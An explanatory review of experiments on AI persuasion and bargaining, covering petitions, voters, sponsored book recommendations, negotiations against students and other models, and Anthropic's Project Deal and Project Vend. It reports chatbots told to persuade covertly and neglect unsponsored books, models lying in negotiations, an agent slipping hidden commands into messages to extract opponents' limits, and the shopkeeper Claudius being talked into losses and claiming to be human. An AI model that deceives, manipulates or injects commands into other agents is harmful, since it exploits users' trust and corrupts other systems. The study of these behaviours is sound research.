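People often agree with a cause and do nothing about it. In two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could get them to act, collecting 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Most participants talked for about seven minutes to a model that argued for a real petition, for instance against facial recognition or for better treatment of pigs. The model had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The rest had a neutral chat. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the campaign.

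| What people did | Experiment | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 2025 | +12.8 points |
| Signed the petition | 2026 | +19.7 points |
| Left the money they had raised with the campaign instead of moving it to another charity | 2025 | +11.3 points |
| Gave a 25p donation to the campaign | 2026 | +6.1 points |
| Gave the campaign part of their own bonus | 2025 | +8p |
| Clicked a screen, up to 100 times, to raise money | 2025 | +2.3 clicks |

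The chatbot clearly got people to act, although the extra clicks depended on a single petition about child poverty.

Persuasiveness does not appear to be one ability, because the chatbot's effects on opinions and on signatures were only weakly related. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the 2025 experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the 2026 experiment. In 2025, chatbots told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for those given other instructions, but won about the same number of signatures.

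This is a reason to doubt any single score for persuasive skill. Most of what we know about which models, prompts and people persuade best comes from opinion scales, and a model that does best on such a scale may be only average at getting people to sign, donate or turn up. A company that tests a new model only on changing opinions could miss its ability to get people to act, which is what a campaign cares about most.

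However, the evidence that the two effects are unrelated is weak. The comparisons cover only 15 and eight cases, so their margins of error are wide (about −0.5 to 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.8), and the two effects could be moderately related. All eight strategies also won a similar number of signatures, which left little variation for the effects on opinion to predict.

Opinions moved mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Supporters may need prompting to act more than they need arguments. The best single strategies were helping people plan when and how they would act (+21.2 points) and leading them through a series of small commitments (+20.6). A prompt that let the model choose from all the strategies did best, at +23.7 points, although in the opinion experiments the equivalent prompt had done worse than one that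 simply asked for facts. The strategies came from published psychology, so the models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of them.

These actions cost little. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to decisions with higher stakes, such as vaccination.

Voting matters more, but researchers can't observe it. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. People moved towards the candidate they had liked less, and further than they typically do after a video advert, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and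 roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to an online summary of the paper.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether a real campaign would get the same results. The petition experiments give another reason for doubt. A voter who comes to like a candidate more may still not vote, and a chatbot that changes no one's preference might win votes by getting existing supporters to turn out.

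### Steering a purchase

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. A program had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People used either an ordinary search page or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones. The last column gives the average share of correct answers, counting people who had noticed nothing as zero.

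| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Spotted which books were promoted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

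People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. The labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance. The five models did about equally well.

The chatbots persuaded partly by neglecting the other books. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often gave the unsponsored ones a flat description or a warning. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did this more, though this is only a correlation. A debater can't do this because the opponent will argue the other side, but the shopping chatbot described all the options itself, to a reader who took it for an adviser.

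The researchers then offered everyone $1 in place of their book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and his co-authors take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the money. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar, so perhaps few cared much which book they had. The researchers had predicted that the chatbots would make people more willing to buy a book, but the chatbots changed only which book people chose.

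When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 per cent of those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot gave up their book for the dollar. Such customers may not return to a real shop, but the experiment covered a single visit, so any damage to the chatbots' reputation could not affect later sales.

### Bargaining

In a negotiation, the other side has its own goal and hides its limits. Suppose someone selling a house has another offer of £200,000, and the buyer could get a similar house for £300,000. Any price in between is better for both than walking away, so they have £100,000 to divide, but neither knows the total.

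In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), students at an American business school negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. Over 68 sessions of a price negotiation of this kind, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the available value on average, equivalent to buying the house in the example for about £240,000. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the role may account for some of its lead.

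The other exercise was about a job offer with several terms, where both sides can gain if each gives way on the terms that matter more to the other. The students, who had just been coached in finding such trades, took 53.8 per cent of the value over 40 sessions, but their lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance (p = 0.27). GPT-5 had extra software in this exercise to track the other side's preferences and plan each round, but as far as we know it had no specific training in negotiation. It still did about as well as people who had practised for an academic term. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that such students negotiate about as well as professionals.

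In the same study, 13 models negotiated with one another, and other models judged how much each lied. The lie rate was 39.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.3 per cent for Grok 4. Models tended to get slightly more of the value when they lied more than their opponents, and slightly less when they had a better reputation than their opponents. But this "reputation" was only a judge's score for behaviour in that negotiation. The two sides never dealt with each other again, so lying had no later consequences.

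#### Deals and feelings

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to negotiate over a chair, a lease and a job. The agents met in about 120,000 negotiations, though *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reports over 180,000 for the published version of the contest. The organisers scored each agent on its share of the value, the total value of its deals, how quickly it reached agreement, and how the other side felt afterwards, which they measured with a questionnaire designed for human negotiators.

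Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and left the other side happier, but they got less out of the deals they reached. Dominant agents got more out of their deals but created less value for the two sides together.

The agent that took the most value for itself slipped commands into its messages to trick other agents into revealing their limits. Whenever an offer was worse than the limit it had discovered, it asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" It ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for how the other side felt. The best agent overall made a long plan before each negotiation, covering its own goals, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranked near the top on both value and the other side's feelings.

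All the agents ran on the same model, so the differences between them came from people's instructions. The contestants had improved these instructions by testing them against other agents in a practice area, much as researchers had done with the prompts for the persuasion contests. Some of the tactics they found, such as the hidden commands, would be useless against a person. In a smaller part of the contest, 259 people held 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their feelings about the agents correlated at 0.54 with those that other agents reported.

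#### Knowing what the other side wants

Models can understand what the other side wants without using it to their advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some models what the other side cared about. The models took this into account accurately and early in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably get better deals. They often gave the other side something it wanted without getting anything valuable in return, and the opening offers influenced the final deal more than each side's priorities did. GPT-4 showed a similar gap between predicting and choosing in the burglar stories.

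*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared small OpenAI models with people negotiating a price of around $230,000. As sellers, the models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. People's most common strategy was to listen attentively and ask questions, which they did 30 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the models.

Feedback seems to help models bargain. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback based on how good their deals were, and used examples that reflected human preferences. They report substantially better bargaining with both prompting and fine-tuning. Sceptics would expect this gain from practice, though GPT-5's results against the students suggest that newer general models may need less of it.

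#### Models that bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, and the agents then bargained with one another for a week without consulting the employees. In the version of the market whose deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods.

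The company also ran three copies of the market that didn't count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Half of all items cost $12 or less. One broken folding bike sold for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus, to the same buyer. People with Haiku didn't seem to notice the difference, since they rated their deals just as fair as people with Opus did.

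Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. This seems to conflict with Vaccaro's contest, but the contestants there wrote and tested detailed instructions, while Anthropic's employees mostly mentioned a preference in a ten-minute interview. The employees were also colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, and at least one asked his agent not to seem like a haggler. Bargaining hard might help more among strangers.

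### A shopkeeper under pressure

Persuaders also have to resist other people's persuasion. Anthropic tested this with a small shop in its San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the company's messaging system.

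The staff soon found that they could talk Claudius into almost anything. It gave out discounts and free items, and it sold tungsten cubes, heavy metal blocks that had become an office craze, at a substantial loss. At one point, it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote in its review of this first phase that it "would not hire Claudius".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The company replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, but it didn't train a model to be a shopkeeper or add special defences against manipulation. It gave Claudius better tools and stricter rules:

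- The stock records always showed what each item had cost, which made it harder to sell at a loss by mistake.
- Claudius could send customers a payment link and collect the money before ordering.
- It had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic counts such procedures among its most effective changes.

The newer models had general retraining, and nobody can say how much that contributed, because the company changed the models, tools and rules over the same period. But the rules and tools helped without making Claudius any better at judging people. For example, requiring payment in advance removes the need to work out which customers are lying.

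Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic attributes this to the manager running on the same model and having the same weaknesses. The two also sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night, until the company tightened their instructions. This fits the theory that small errors can grow in a long conversation, especially when neither side corrects them.

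Customers found other weaknesses. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both models were ready to agree until someone told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Another employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius offered to hire them as its security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. After someone proposed changing this to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who later had their own version of the shop, also found ways to get things for free.

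In effect, the customers were the ones practising, on an AI that behaved like a person. They had months to learn what worked on Claudius, and they told one another about it. Claudius had its notes, its customer records and whatever rules its developers added after each failure. Anthropic admits that the shop also did better partly because staff got tired of asking for discounts.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The same manner probably helped Claude win volunteers' trust in the week of texting. General post-training may therefore make a model more charming but less able to refuse people.

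### Weeks, groups and voices

The shop was the only one of these tasks that had all the difficulties of the union official's pay dispute.

| Task | Other side adapts | Reputation to keep | Private information | Delayed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning signatures or donations | No | No | No | No |
| Winning over voters | No | No | No | Only in a follow-up survey |
| Recommending a book | No | No | Only which books were sponsored | No |
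| Bargaining with students | Yes, for up to six rounds | No | Yes | No |
| Running a shop | Yes, for months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model also made its worst mistakes there. These mistakes are a poor measure of social skill alone, because Claudius also had to find suppliers and set prices, and the early versions ran on an older model than the one that bargained with students. But they show that a good result in a single conversation is weak evidence of how a model will do in a job that lasts for months.

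The evidence on longer contact is mixed. One chatbot won more trust than a person did over a week, but another hardly changed anyone's political views in eight weeks of quiet argument. Even with the AI that beat champion debaters, most of the change in people's opinions had faded when researchers asked again months later. These studies differ too much for us to tell how the length of contact itself affects the results.

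Some bargaining research suggests that relationships matter more over time. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a study in which people who felt better about one negotiation did better financially in the next. If that also holds for models, the warm agents in the contest, which got less out of each deal, might catch up over several rounds. The contest couldn't test this because every negotiation was a single encounter. Vaccaro and Curhan treat it as an open question, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a person.

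In a group, a persuader may please one member by annoying another. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes games in which 216 Americans traded chips in groups of three, for real money. The researchers then had models replay the same games. According to Vaccaro and Curhan's summary, the groups of models gained about as much in total as the groups of people. The models made cautious offers that the others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Since the models played only among themselves, the games don't show whether a model could bargain well in a group of people. Cicero did play Diplomacy in groups with people, who were about half as likely to follow its suggestions as one another's.

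Project Vend and Project Deal also took place inside an organisation, but the customers were employees of the company that built the model. They knew its weaknesses, and some enjoyed exploiting them. Neither project tested a manager's tasks, such as getting two departments to cooperate or telling someone that their project has to stop.

All the language models in these experiments communicated in writing. Project Debater spoke to a live audience, but it wasn't a general-purpose language model. In speech, a persuader has to decide when to interrupt and how to fill a silence without seeming pushy. A model that types can write its reply without being interrupted, so its written results are weak evidence about how it would do in a meeting.
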